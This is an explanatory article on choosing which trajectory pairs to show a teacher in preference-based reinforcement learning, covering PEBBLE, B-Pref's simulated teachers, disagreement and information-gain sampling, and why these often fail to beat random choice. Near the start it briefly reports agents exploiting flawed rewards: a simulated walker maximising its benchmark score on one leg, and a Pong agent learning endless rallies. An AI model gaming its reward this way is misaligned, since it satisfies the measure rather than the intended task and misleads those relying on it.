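# Choosing which trajectory pairs to ask about in preference-based reinforcement learning: disagreement, similarity and hybrid sampling

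## How an agent learns from comparisons, and where the choice of query enters

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays a video game, on judgements of which of two pieces of its behaviour is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, the reward, after every step and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) to collect as much reward as it can. Somebody has to write the function that computes the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A hand-written reward can also encourage the wrong behaviour. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a simulated two-legged walker trained on its benchmark's own reward reached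 the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 judgements from a human, it learned to use both.

The preference-based approach replaces the written reward with a learned one. A teacher compares two short clips, a neural network (the reward model) learns to assign more reward to the kind of behaviour the teacher prefers, and the agent trains on the network's output. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query, and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Since the agent practises without human help, saving human time means asking for fewer comparisons, and one way to do that is to choose carefully which clips to show.

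### The training loop

A segment is a short run of consecutive observations and actions, and a query is a pair of segments. In most of the experiments in this field the loop runs like this:

1. The agent acts in the environment with its current policy, and the program stores every step.
2. At fixed intervals there is a feedback session. The program cuts segments out of the stored experience and picks a batch of pairs.
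3. The teacher answers each query: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. A teacher who cannot compare the two may also pass, and the program then drops the query.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the answers collected so far.
5. The agent goes on training, now on the rewards that the refitted model predicts, until the next session.

The choice of query is step 2. In the published pseudocode it is a single call to a function named SAMPLE, so a researcher can change the sampling rule without changing the rest of the loop. The simplest rule is uniform sampling, which picks pairs at random and serves as the baseline for all the others. The more elaborate rules usually begin with a random draw too. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they planned to show, scored each pair by how much several reward models differed on it,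 and kept the top tenth.

A rule for choosing queries can only pick from trajectories the agent has already produced. The answers change the reward, the new reward changes the agent's behaviour, and that behaviour supplies the next pool of candidates. This makes it hard to predict a rule's effect from the quality of one batch. It also rules out asking every query at the start. When Christiano and colleagues tried that, the early clips taught the reward model only part of the true reward. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

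*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark from Berkeley, is the usual reference for segment lengths and query budgets. It includes two simulated locomotion tasks, a two-legged Walker and a four-legged Quadruped, and two tasks for a robot arm. On the locomotion tasks, a segment has 50 steps, and the reward model is an ensemble of three networks that learn the same task. The budget is 500, 1,000 or 2,000 queries, split into ten sessions of 50, 100 or 200. Sessions occur every 20,000 steps on Walker and every 30,000 on Quadruped, so the queries run out after roughly 200,000 and 300,000 steps, respectively. The arm tasks use shorter segments (25 steps) and far bigger budgets (10,000 or 20,000 queries). At the pace of Christiano's contractors, a person would need about two hours to answer 2,000 queries and between 17 and 28 hours to answer 20,000.

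How many queries to ask in each session is a separate decision from which ones to ask. Lee and colleagues also tried asking more queries in early sessions or more in later ones, keeping the total fixed, and saw no big gain on most tasks.

### From answers to a reward

To learn from an answer, the program needs an assumption about how rewards produce preferences. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $R_A$ for the sum of the rewards over segment A and $R_B$ for the sum over segment B. The probability that the teacher prefers A is

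$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(\beta R_A)}{\exp(\beta R_A) + \exp(\beta R_B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(R_A - R_B))}$$

The constant β is the teacher's rationality. At β = 0 the teacher chooses either segment with equal probability, whatever the rewards, and as β grows the teacher almost always chooses the better one. Since β multiplies the difference in reward, the same β describes a more reliable teacher on a task with large rewards than on one with small rewards. A value such as β = 1 is therefore hard to compare across tasks without knowing the scale of their rewards.

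The reward model predicts preferences with the same formula, with its own predicted rewards in place of the true ones and with β left out (in effect, set to 1). Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of answered queries:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(A,B,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,y_A \log \hat{P}(A \succ B) + y_B \log \hat{P}(B \succ A)\,\right]$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the model's predicted probability, and the label $y = (y_A, y_B)$ is (1, 0) if the teacher preferred A, (0, 1) if B, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Because of the minus sign, minimizing the loss raises the probability that the model gives to the teacher's answers.

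Take two segments of 50 steps. The reward model predicts an average of 0.06 per step for A and 0.04 for B, which makes $R_A = 3$ and $R_B = 2$. The difference is 1, and the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the teacher does pick A, the loss on this query is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the teacher picks B, it is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference is the predicted probability minus the label: the expected answer widens the gap between A and B with a force of 0.27, and the surprising one narrows it with a force of 0.73. A tie also narrows it, with a force of 0.23. (A simulated teacher whose true rewards happened to be 3 and 2 would pick A 73% of the time at β = 1, 99% at β = 5 and 52% at β = 0.1.)

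This arithmetic gives the first reason to choose queries carefully. If the model already gives A a probability of 0.99 and the teacher picks A, the loss is 0.01 and the model barely changes, though the answer took the teacher the same few seconds as any other. If the teacher clicks B by mistake, the loss is 4.6, and the mistake changes the reward model much more than a correct answer would have. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random, reasoning that people make some errors however obvious the right answer is. The predicted probability then never exceeds 0.95, and the same mistake gives a loss of about 2.8.

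In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which covers the same formula in language model training, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Adding 5 to the predicted reward of every step leaves all the probabilities unchanged if the two segments have the same length, as they do in B-Pref. The learned reward therefore has no meaningful zero, and researchers judge it mainly by how well an agent trained on it performs.

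### PEBBLE

Most of the experiments that compare query rules use one algorithm, PEBBLE, which addresses the problem that the reward function changes after every feedback session. Christiano and colleagues handled this with on-policy methods, which update the policy only on fresh experience from the current policy. These methods work with a changing reward, but they discard experience after using it, so they need many steps. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that keeps past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly.

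Each step in a replay buffer is stored with the reward that an earlier reward model assigned to it, so an agent that trains on the buffer learns from several outdated reward models at once. PEBBLE fixes this by recomputing the reward of every stored step after each update of the reward model, which Lee and colleagues call relabelling. This requires computation but no human time.

PEBBLE's other addition comes before the first query. An untrained policy moves more or less at random, and two clips of a robot twitching on the floor are hard to rank, and ranking them is of little use. So for the first 10,000 steps PEBBLE trains the agent on a reward unrelated to the task, the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbour among the states already visited. This reward is higher for unfamiliar states, so the agent learns to spread out, which gives the first feedback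 session a variety of behaviour to draw on.

In an ablation on Quadruped with 1,400 queries, relabelling alone improved performance significantly, and the exploration phase improved both learning speed and final performance. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with the same number of queries matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. A version of Christiano's method did not match its own counterpart trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 queries. This comparison somewhat favours PEBBLE because the two methods differ in several ways, but when Lee and colleagues added the same exploration phase to the older method, it also improved on Walker and Quadruped.

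PEBBLE is still the usual base algorithm. *PRIMT* (2025) uses it for every method it compares, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) builds on it for its main experiments, and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) modifies its loop to weigh several teachers in a new way. This makes results from different papers easier to compare, but it also means that findings about query rules often come only from tests within PEBBLE.

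### Simulated teachers

Most of these studies replace the human teacher with a short program that looks up the true reward of both segments, which the agent never sees, and reports the preference. One reason is that human answers take too long to collect. Comparing four query rules on a single task, with ten runs each and 2,000 queries per run, takes 80,000 answers, or between 67 and 111 hours of uninterrupted work. Christiano and colleagues averaged three or five runs for their simulated teacher but could show only one run per task for real people. The other reason is that researchers can score the agent against the simulated teacher's true reward, whereas a person's reward function is unknown.

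Lee and colleagues consider the obvious simulated teacher, one that never makes mistakes, unrealistic. B-Pref therefore offers six simulated teachers, five of which differ from a perfect teacher in exactly one way.

| Teacher | Name in B-Pref | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Oracle | Always prefers the segment with more true reward (β → ∞) |
| Noisy | Stoc | Draws its answer from the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 |
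| Mistaken | Mistake | Answers perfectly, then flips the answer with probability 0.1 |
| Skipping | Skip | Declines if even the better segment earns too little |
| Indifferent | Equal | Declares a tie if the two rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Myopic | Discounts earlier steps by a factor of 0.9 per step |

The thresholds for "too little" and "close" both equal a tenth of the current policy's average return over one segment, so they change as the policy does. If the agent averages a return of 400 over a 1,000-step episode, its average over a 50-step segment is 20, and the threshold is 2. The short-sighted teacher puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step segment.

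The noisy and the mistaken teacher are easy to lump together, and for the choice of queries they behave quite differently. With a true reward gap of 0.5 the noisy teacher is wrong 38% of the time, and with a gap of 5 it is wrong less than 1% of the time. The mistaken teacher is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. A rule that favours close pairs will therefore collect many more wrong answers from the first and no more than usual from the second. (Two traps for anyone who goes back to the originals: the paper's appendix prints the mistaken teacher's error rate as 0, where its main text and the released code for *B-Pref* have 0.1; and in that code a β of −1 stands for the perfect teacher, while in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* it means a teacher who systematically prefers the worse segment.)

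Wrong answers hurt performance the most. PEBBLE and the older method often did poorly with the noisy and the mistaken teacher. On Quadruped, agents did better with the teachers that skipped queries or declared ties than with the perfect teacher, which has to name a winner even when the difference is negligible.

Simulated teachers stand in for people reasonably well on average, but unevenly across tasks. In Christiano's robotics experiments, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to just as efficient. On one task, a four-legged Ant, human answers were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told the contractors to prefer an upright robot. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained one method with each kind of teacher on seven fixed datasets and reports average scores of 78.6 for the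 simulated teacher and 75.5 for humans. Most of that gap comes from two walking datasets, on one of which the score fell from 108.1 with the simulated teacher to 90.8 with humans. *SPEAR* (2026) argues that a teacher with access to the true reward defeats the purpose of learning from preferences. It uses vision-language models (networks that take in both images and text) instead, while conceding that these are fallible and cost money to query.

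A B-Pref teacher's errors either depend on the rewards of the two segments or are entirely random, whereas a person's errors also depend on what the clips look like. Christiano and colleagues suspected that confusing short clips were the reason their agent never got past the first level of the game Qbert with human feedback. A query rule that tends to select confusing clips would therefore do worse with human teachers, but tests with simulated teachers would not show this.

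### Two efficiencies, and how to read a learning curve

Feedback efficiency is the performance an agent reaches per answered query, and improving it saves human time. Sample efficiency is the performance per step taken in the environment, and improving it saves computation or wear on a physical robot. Which matters more depends on prices. For their 2017 Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25 per run and 5,000 human answers cost about $36, so neither cost dominated.

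The number of queries is only a proxy for human effort. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which has teachers rate single trajectories, notes that comparison methods require a person to assess twice as many trajectories with the same query budget. A pair also counts as one query whether the person needs two seconds or ten to judge it.

Results are usually shown as a learning curve, with environment steps on the horizontal axis and the true return, the sum of true rewards over an episode, on the vertical axis. The line shows the mean over several runs that differ only in their random seed, and a shaded band shows the spread. Plots often include a curve for an agent trained directly on the true reward, as a practical ceiling. B-Pref divides by that agent's return to get a normalised score. If every rule receives the same number of answers at the same steps, a higher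 curve means both better feedback efficiency and better sample efficiency. If the schedules differ, the plot shows only sample efficiency.

Learning speed and final return are separate measures. Suppose uniform sampling brings Walker to a return of 600 after 300,000 steps, another rule gets there after 200,000, and both level off at 900. The second rule reaches 600 in fewer steps and with fewer queries, but it does not produce a better agent. If the experiment had stopped at 250,000 steps, the second rule would have seemed to produce a clearly better one.

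The bands around learning curves measure different things in different papers. B-Pref's show the standard deviation over ten runs. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* uses the standard error, also over ten runs, which for the same data is about a third as wide. The centre line varies too. *Residual Reward Models* reports the mean of the middle half of the runs, because outliers and high variance are common in preference-based learning.

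Papers also often call one method more "stable" than another, and the word has two meanings. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use "stability" only for small fluctuations within a single run, and call agreement between runs "reproducibility". Their measures of stability include drawdown, which is how far performance has fallen below its best level so far. They measure reproducibility by the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of the runs. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) addresses stability within a run and explicitly does not address reproducibility.

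A plot of the mean with a band around it often cannot distinguish runs that settle at different levels from runs that each swing between levels. If five of ten runs stay at 300 and the other five at 900, the mean is 600 and the standard deviation is 300 throughout. Both values are the same if all ten runs swing between 300 and 900, with half up and half down at any moment, so the plots are identical. The remedy in the first case is to run the training several times and keep a good agent, while in the second it is to save the agent when it is performing well. Telling the cases apart requires seeing the individual runs, which *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* plots behind the mean, five to a panel.

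## Disagreement sampling: asking where the reward models differ

An answer that the reward model already predicts adds little information, so a query rule needs to find pairs for which the model's prediction is uncertain. A single network's confidence is a poor measure of this, because it can be high even for behaviour unlike anything in the training data. Disagreement sampling, the rule that Christiano and colleagues used, therefore compares the predictions of several reward models. If the models all fit the answers so far but rank a new pair differently, those answers don't determine which trajectory is preferred, and a new answer will contradict some of the models.

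### The algorithm

Disagreement sampling fills each feedback session in four steps:

1. Draw a pool of candidate pairs at random from the stored experience, for example 1,000 pairs for a session of 100 queries.
2. For each pair, let every reward model predict the probability that the teacher prefers A.
3. Compute the variance of these probabilities across the ensemble.
4. Send the 100 pairs with the highest variance to the teacher.

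With $M$ models, predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and an average prediction $\bar{p}$, the score of a pair is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

The score is 0 if all the models predict the same probability, and peaks at 0.25 if half are certain of A and half of B. Scoring takes no human time and little computation. With three models and 50-step segments, scoring 1,000 pairs requires 300,000 reward predictions, and Lee and colleagues use small networks (three layers of 256 units).

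Models that learn the same task differ partly because they start from different random weights. Training makes their predictions agree where the answers determine the reward, but elsewhere the predictions still depend partly on the starting weights. Christiano and colleagues added a second source of variety by training each model on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so each model missed about 37% of them. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), a study of learning rewards from fixed datasets of recorded behaviour, found that different starting weights gave enough variety without this resampling.

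Shin and colleagues also describe a version of the score in which each model votes for the segment it rates higher. If a fraction $p$ of the models votes for A, the variance of the votes is $p(1-p)$. Voting discards each model's confidence. Predictions of (0.49, 0.51, 0.51) and (0.01, 0.99, 0.99) both split the vote one to two and score 0.22, while the variances of the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.21. With three models, the vote score can only be 0 or 0.22, so it cannot rank the pairs on which the models split. With seven models, the number Shin and colleagues normally use, it can take four values.

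### Disagreement as a way of ruling rewards out

The vote score makes most sense for a teacher who never makes mistakes. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, treat every possible setting of the reward network as a hypothesis about what the teacher wants. If the teacher prefers A to B, the program discards every hypothesis that ranks B higher. Their method only asks about pairs that two surviving hypotheses rank in opposite ways, so either answer removes at least one hypothesis. If the ensemble is a fair sample of the surviving hypotheses, an evenly split vote means that either answer removes about half of the surviving hypotheses.

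From this, Xie and colleagues derive a limit on the number of queries needed to reach a given error rate, meaning the share of pairs on which the learned reward and the teacher disagree. The limit grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/error, so reducing the error from 10% to 1% takes about as many queries as reducing it from 1% to 0.1%. It also grows with the flexibility of the reward model, which can be very large for a neural network, so the result doesn't help set a query budget. The result also requires every answer to be correct, because a single wrong answer permanently rules out the true reward. To address this, Xie and colleagues discard candidate rewards more cautiously, allowing for a chosen fraction of wrong answers in each batch.

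An ordinary reward model never rules out a hypothesis completely, so one wrong answer does less damage. But if the teacher's answers are partly random, some pairs stay uncertain no matter how often the teacher compares them.

### Toss-ups and open questions

A prediction of 0.5 can mean that the model has not learned enough to rank the pair (epistemic uncertainty), or that the two segments are about equally good and the teacher's answer is close to random (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels remove only the epistemic uncertainty.

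Entropy sampling, which Lee and colleagues include among their query rules, does not separate the two. It picks the pairs for which one model's prediction has the highest entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and falls to 0 as the prediction approaches certainty. Ranking pairs by entropy is the same as ranking them by how close their two predicted returns are.

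Here are three reward models' predictions for four trajectory pairs. The entropy column uses the average of the three predictions, and the last column is explained below.

| Pair | Predictions | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Split | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.107 | 1.00 | 0.354 |
| Near toss-up | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.0017 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
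| Clear winner | 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.0014 | 0.30 | 0.022 |

Entropy gives the toss-up and the split pair the same score. Variance scores the split pair far above every other pair and the toss-up lowest. This is the right order if the models are correct about the toss-up, because the teacher's answer would then be random and would not favour any of the three models.

Zero variance means only that the reward models make the same prediction, though, and that prediction can be wrong. Three networks may all predict 0.5 because none of them has learned to tell the two segments apart, in which case a few labels could improve all three. The value of a label also depends on the teacher, since with a perfect simulated teacher even a pair that looks like a toss-up has a definite answer worth learning.

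### Expected information gain

Shin and colleagues compare the disagreement score with one that measures directly how much an answer would tell the program about which model is right. They credit the formula to a 2011 paper by Houlsby and colleagues. With an ensemble, it becomes

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(p_i)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was correct. For the split pair, the average prediction is 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit. The three models have entropies of 0.469, 1 and 0.469 bits, which average 0.646, so the gain is 0.354 bits. For the toss-up, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0.

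Variance and information gain usually favour the same pairs, but they can rank two pairs differently. In the table, the near toss-up has slightly more variance than the clear winner but less than a quarter of its information gain. When the predictions are close together, the gain is approximately the variance divided by $1.39\,\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, so the same variance gives a larger gain when $\bar{p}$ is near 0 or 1. That seems reasonable, since predictions of 0.90 and 0.99 give A odds of 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. The variance between those two predictions is small, so choosing pairs by variance tends to favour those with nearly equal predicted returns.

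The vote score ranks pairs in the same order as information gain for a teacher who always prefers the segment with more reward. Each model is then certain of its answer, so the second term of the formula is zero and the gain is the entropy of the vote, which gives the same ranking as $p(1-p)$.

A query with high information gain may not improve the agent, because the answer can settle which model is right about a kind of behaviour that the agent will never show again. Christiano and colleagues would have preferred to choose queries by the expected value of information, which measures how much the answer is expected to improve the agent. They call the variance rule "a crude approximation" and report that it made performance worse on some tasks.

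### A rule with a guarantee, under strong assumptions

None of these scores comes with a proof that it needs few labels when the teacher's answers are noisy. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives such a proof for a simpler problem. The task is to learn which response people prefer in every pair from a fixed pool, where each pair is two language model responses to the same prompt. The method uses one linear model instead of an ensemble, with a confidence interval around its estimate of each pair's difference in reward.

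Their practical rule is a heuristic that subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the half-width of the interval and picks the pair with the highest result. The score is positive only if the interval contains zero, that is, if the model cannot yet say which response is better. Take three pairs:

| Estimated difference | Half-width | Interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
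| 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.09 to 0.11 | 0.09 |

A rule based only on the width would choose the pair with a difference of 2.0, although the better response is already clear. Entropy sampling would choose the pair with a difference of 0.01, where the model is already fairly precise and the responses are nearly equal. The new rule chooses the pair in between.

The main guarantee belongs to a different and more complicated algorithm in the same paper. It works in rounds, calculates how best to divide the labels among the pairs, and drops each pair once its better response is clear. With high probability it ranks every pair in the pool correctly. The leading term in the number of labels it needs is, up to logarithmic factors,

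$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\max_{z}\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2_{H(\lambda,\theta^*)^{-1}}}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector of a pair, $\theta^*$ is the vector of true weights in the linear model, and $\lambda$ is the division of labels among the pairs. The numerator is the squared uncertainty about a pair under that division, and the denominator is the pair's squared true difference in reward. The pair with the largest ratio determines how many labels are needed, and halving its reward difference quadruples the ratio if the uncertainty stays the same.

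Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any equally reliable method, and show that $\rho^*$ exceeds the corresponding quantity in that bound by at most a constant factor that depends on the largest true difference in the pool. This factor is 2.8 if no difference exceeds 3, 19 if none exceeds 5, and about 2,750 if none exceeds 10. "Near-optimal" is therefore a strong claim only for pools in which people sometimes disagree about even the easiest pairs.

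The proof also requires that the true reward is linear in known features, that answers follow the assumed formula, and that no pair is an exact tie. The algorithm must know in advance a lower limit on how sharply preferences respond to reward. At the end, it asks all the queries from its main rounds a second time, because the confidence intervals are not valid for data it chose based on earlier answers.

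Zhao and Jun prove that the heuristic has an advantage on one constructed example, which has $d$ unrelated pairs, all with a difference of 1 except for one with a small difference ε. Asking about the pair with the widest interval takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while the heuristic takes on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. On human comparisons of chatbot responses, averaged over 50 runs, the heuristic also led to better predictions of held-out preferences than five alternatives. A rule based mainly on width did well early and then stalled, while choosing the smallest estimated difference started slowly and caught up.

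Very little of this is guaranteed to hold in the training loop where disagreement sampling is used, because the pool changes as the agent learns and the reward model is a nonlinear network. The goal also differs, since ranking every pair correctly requires only the sign of each difference, but an agent that trades one kind of reward against another also needs its size.

### Where the score fails

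Disagreement sampling uses the spread of the ensemble's predictions to measure the reward models' uncertainty. Three models are very few for this. Suppose all 1,000 candidate pairs should have the same score, and the three predictions for each pair were independent draws from a bell curve. A tenth of the pairs would still score more than 2.3 times the average by chance, and the program would send those to the teacher. With seven models, the top tenth would score more than 1.8 times the average.

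It is hard to say how much ensemble size matters in practice. Shin and colleagues tried ensembles of 3, 7 and 14 reward models on a dataset of a hopping robot and got average returns of 1,025, 1,116 and 1,100 over three runs each. But in their control experiments on the same dataset, an agent trained on a constant reward scored 1,193 and one trained on the true reward scored 1,152. Because a constant reward does this well, returns on this dataset are a poor measure of the quality of a learned reward.

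The models are also far from independent. They usually have the same architecture and learn from the same or heavily overlapping answers. Large models often share parameters too, because separate copies take a lot of memory and compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models built as separate output layers on a single language model. One pass through the network gives ten scores, but if the shared part doesn't capture some feature of the text, none of the scores will reflect it.

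The most direct evidence that the spread can be a bad measure comes from language models. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) picked pairs of summaries by the same variance score and found no significant improvement. On synthetic data, where the true amount of randomness was known, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates correlated only weakly with the truth, even in the best case, which the paper gives as the likely reason for the failure. This result may not hold for small networks on simulated robots, but it shows that an ensemble does not guarantee a useful uncertainty estimate.

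A batch can be bad even if every pair in it is scored perfectly, because the program scores each pair separately and refits the models only after the session. Suppose the models disagree about whether dragging a leg is bad. Every pair in which one robot drags a leg will score highly, and the teacher may answer the same question 40 times when five answers would have settled it. Zhao and Jun built a synthetic version of this problem for the rule that picks the pairs with the smallest estimated difference. Of 100 pairs, 40 had small differences and shared one irrelevant direction in feature space. The rule used most of its labels on those 40 and left many of the easy pairs uncertain.

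Refitting the ensemble after every answer would avoid most of the repetition but would make the teacher wait. In a small study with six people, Shin and colleagues could not update the ensemble fast enough between queries, so they collected 100 answers from each person in advance and used the sampling rules to choose among those. The usual remedy for repetition is to choose queries for each batch that differ from one another.

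Errors that all the models share are harder to fix. Suppose that in the early clips, the robot with the higher torso always walked further. The models may all learn to reward height, and predict with probabilities of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 that the teacher will prefer a robot standing still to one crawling forward. The variance is below 0.0001, so disagreement sampling will not send this pair to the teacher, although the correct answer would change the models more than almost any other. Entropy and information gain are also low because they use the same predictions. The agent then trains on the faulty reward and learns to stand still. Uniform sampling would still include such pairs as often as they occur in the pool, which is a good reason to keep some random queries in every batch.

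Finally, the score doesn't account for whether the teacher can answer. Information gain can in principle, because its formula includes the teacher's rationality β. For a teacher with β = 0.1 instead of 1, the gain on the split pair falls from 0.354 bits to about 0.006, while the variance score, which leaves β out, stays at 0.107. But a single β doesn't capture which clips are confusing to watch or outside a particular teacher's expertise, and the usual training loop doesn't estimate either. Letting the teacher skip a pair keeps bad answers out of the data, but the teacher has still spent time watching the clips. The models also disagree as much as before, so similar pairs can rank highest again in the next session.

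## When disagreement sampling beats random choice

Disagreement sampling beats uniform sampling in some experiments, makes no difference in others, and occasionally does worse. The first comparison, by Christiano and colleagues, already had mixed results. They trained agents with both rules on simulated robots (700 answers from a perfect simulated teacher, five runs per task) and on Atari games (5,500 answers, three runs). Both versions used an ensemble of three reward models, so only the choice of queries differed. They show which tasks disagreement sampling did worse on, and by how much, only in the learning curves.

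Two features of this experiment make its result hard to interpret. Training on a learned reward tended to be less stable and more variable than training on the true one, so with three or five runs, two equally good sampling rules could easily appear to differ. On the robots, a quarter of the answers concerned clips from an untrained policy. At that point the reward models had learned little or nothing, so their disagreement mostly reflected their random starting weights.

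### Seven possible explanations

Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a master's dissertation at Oxford, tried to find out why the results were mixed, and listed seven possible causes:

1. The program never retrains the reward models from scratch, so early answers influence them more than late ones.
2. The batches are too large, so the program asks nearly the same question many times.
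3. The score that ranks the pairs is the wrong one.
4. The method of estimating uncertainty is the wrong one.
5. The uncertainty estimates are poor whatever the method.
6. The reward is so easy to learn that random queries are good enough.
7. The agent too rarely produces clips that are worth asking about.

The first five are faults in the procedure, which a researcher could fix. The last two are properties of the task.

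To test them, Clarke counted how many answers an agent needed before it solved a task. The experiments used a perfect simulated teacher and an ensemble of five reward models, and the program drew ten candidate pairs for each query, as in the 2017 experiments. The main difference from the usual loop was that Clarke trained a new agent from scratch after each round of queries. This takes a lot of computation, but the agent never learns from outdated rewards.

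Most of the tests used CartPole, a standard beginner's task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Even on this simple task, the results varied so much that the first comparison needed 40 runs per rule to shrink the error bars. That comparison showed no significant difference between uniform sampling and any of the four scores Clarke tried.

Retraining the reward models from scratch reduced the number of answers needed, but it did so for uniform sampling too, and the two rules still performed about equally (20 runs each). When the program picked pairs by information gain, it also needed fewer answers choosing one pair at a time than choosing ten. Clarke calls this good evidence that large batches are one cause of failure, but it is a little weaker than that because only six runs used single queries. In those runs the agent apparently also retrained after every answer,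 which may account for part of the improvement.

With both changes in place, Clarke compared the four scores again: disagreement, information gain, entropy, and the "variation ratio", which is 1 minus the average predicted probability of the likelier answer. For a choice between two segments, the variation ratio and the entropy of the average prediction always rank pairs in the same order, so the four scores gave only three different rules. Clarke also replaced the ensemble with dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units. After 20 runs of each version, none differed significantly from uniform sampling. On this task, at least, the crudeness of the variance score was not why disagreement sampling failed to beat uniform sampling.

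### Are the uncertainty estimates any good?

To test the information-gain estimates, Clarke added 50 copies of one pair to a pool of 50 candidates. Uniform sampling spent about half its queries on that pair and performed poorly. Information gain did not perform significantly worse than it had on ordinary CartPole (20 runs), so it is unlikely that a bug or badly chosen settings had made its scores useless.

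The test is lenient, though, because the program refitted the reward models after every answer, and a model that has just fitted an answer will usually be fairly sure about an exact copy of the same question. It gives little evidence about whether the score can rank 50 different questions. A second measurement was less favourable. A pool full of copies should have a lower average information gain than an ordinary one, since the program learns nothing new from most of it, but the measured average was 0.16 with the copies and 0.06 without them. Clarke attributes this to the estimates being unreliable when the models have seen only a few answers.

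That would explain the CartPole result. The task took only about 30 answers to solve, and disagreement sampling can't help if a task is solved before the estimates become useful. In an image-classification experiment that Clarke cites, information gain had no advantage over random choice before about the 50th labelled example.

Clarke also raised a problem that none of the tests addressed. The score for each pair doesn't account for what its answer would imply about other pairs. If the teacher has already preferred A to B, learning that B is better than C also shows that A is better than C, while an answer about two unrelated clips ranks only those two.

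### When useful clips are rare

To test the last two explanations, Clarke needed a task with adjustable difficulty and chose a four-by-four grid in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell. In the simplest version, 17% of the clips from an agent moving at random earn the reward, so about 28% of random pairs have a clear winner. With uniform sampling, the agent solved this version using few answers. Information gain did not improve on this result, although Clarke ran the comparison only once.

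The harder version adds a lava cell, where the agent loses 1 point, near the goal. Clarke also shortened the clips to a single step. About 95% of clips now earned nothing, 4% ended in the lava and 1% reached the goal. Disagreement and information gain both needed fewer answers than uniform sampling, averaged over three random seeds. Shorter clips are less likely to contain a reward, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from the lava and how much from the clip length.

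In this grid, uniform sampling with an ensemble did worse than uniform sampling with one reward model, so the gain from disagreement did not come just from averaging several models. The variation ratio also did significantly worse than disagreement, which Clarke found surprising. The likely reason is that about 90% of random pairs in this grid are ties between two clips in which nothing happens. Once the reward models have learned to predict 0.5 for such a pair, the variation ratio ranks it highest and disagreement ranks it lowest. In CartPole, all the scores performed about equally.

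Clarke concluded that whether disagreement sampling helps depends on two properties of the task: how many answers a good reward model needs, and how often the agent produces informative clips. If a few answers are enough, the uncertainty estimates never become good enough to matter. If informative clips are so rare that the candidate pool contains none, no rule can select them, and uniform sampling fails too. Disagreement sampling should help on tasks between these two extremes.

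A rule that keeps the best tenth of its candidates can increase the share of useful queries at most tenfold. In the grid with lava, about 2% of random pairs include a clip that reaches the goal. Uniform sampling would select about one such pair in 50 queries, while a perfect rule could select all ten or so from a pool of 500 candidates. If half of all pairs are useful, even a perfect rule can only double their share. If only one pair in 100,000 is useful, a pool of 20,000 candidates for 2,000 queries will most likely contain none.

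A larger pool would help in the last case, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clips, and 1,000 clips already make almost 500,000 pairs. Clarke suggests that the agent could instead generate behaviour specifically to get informative answers from the teacher.

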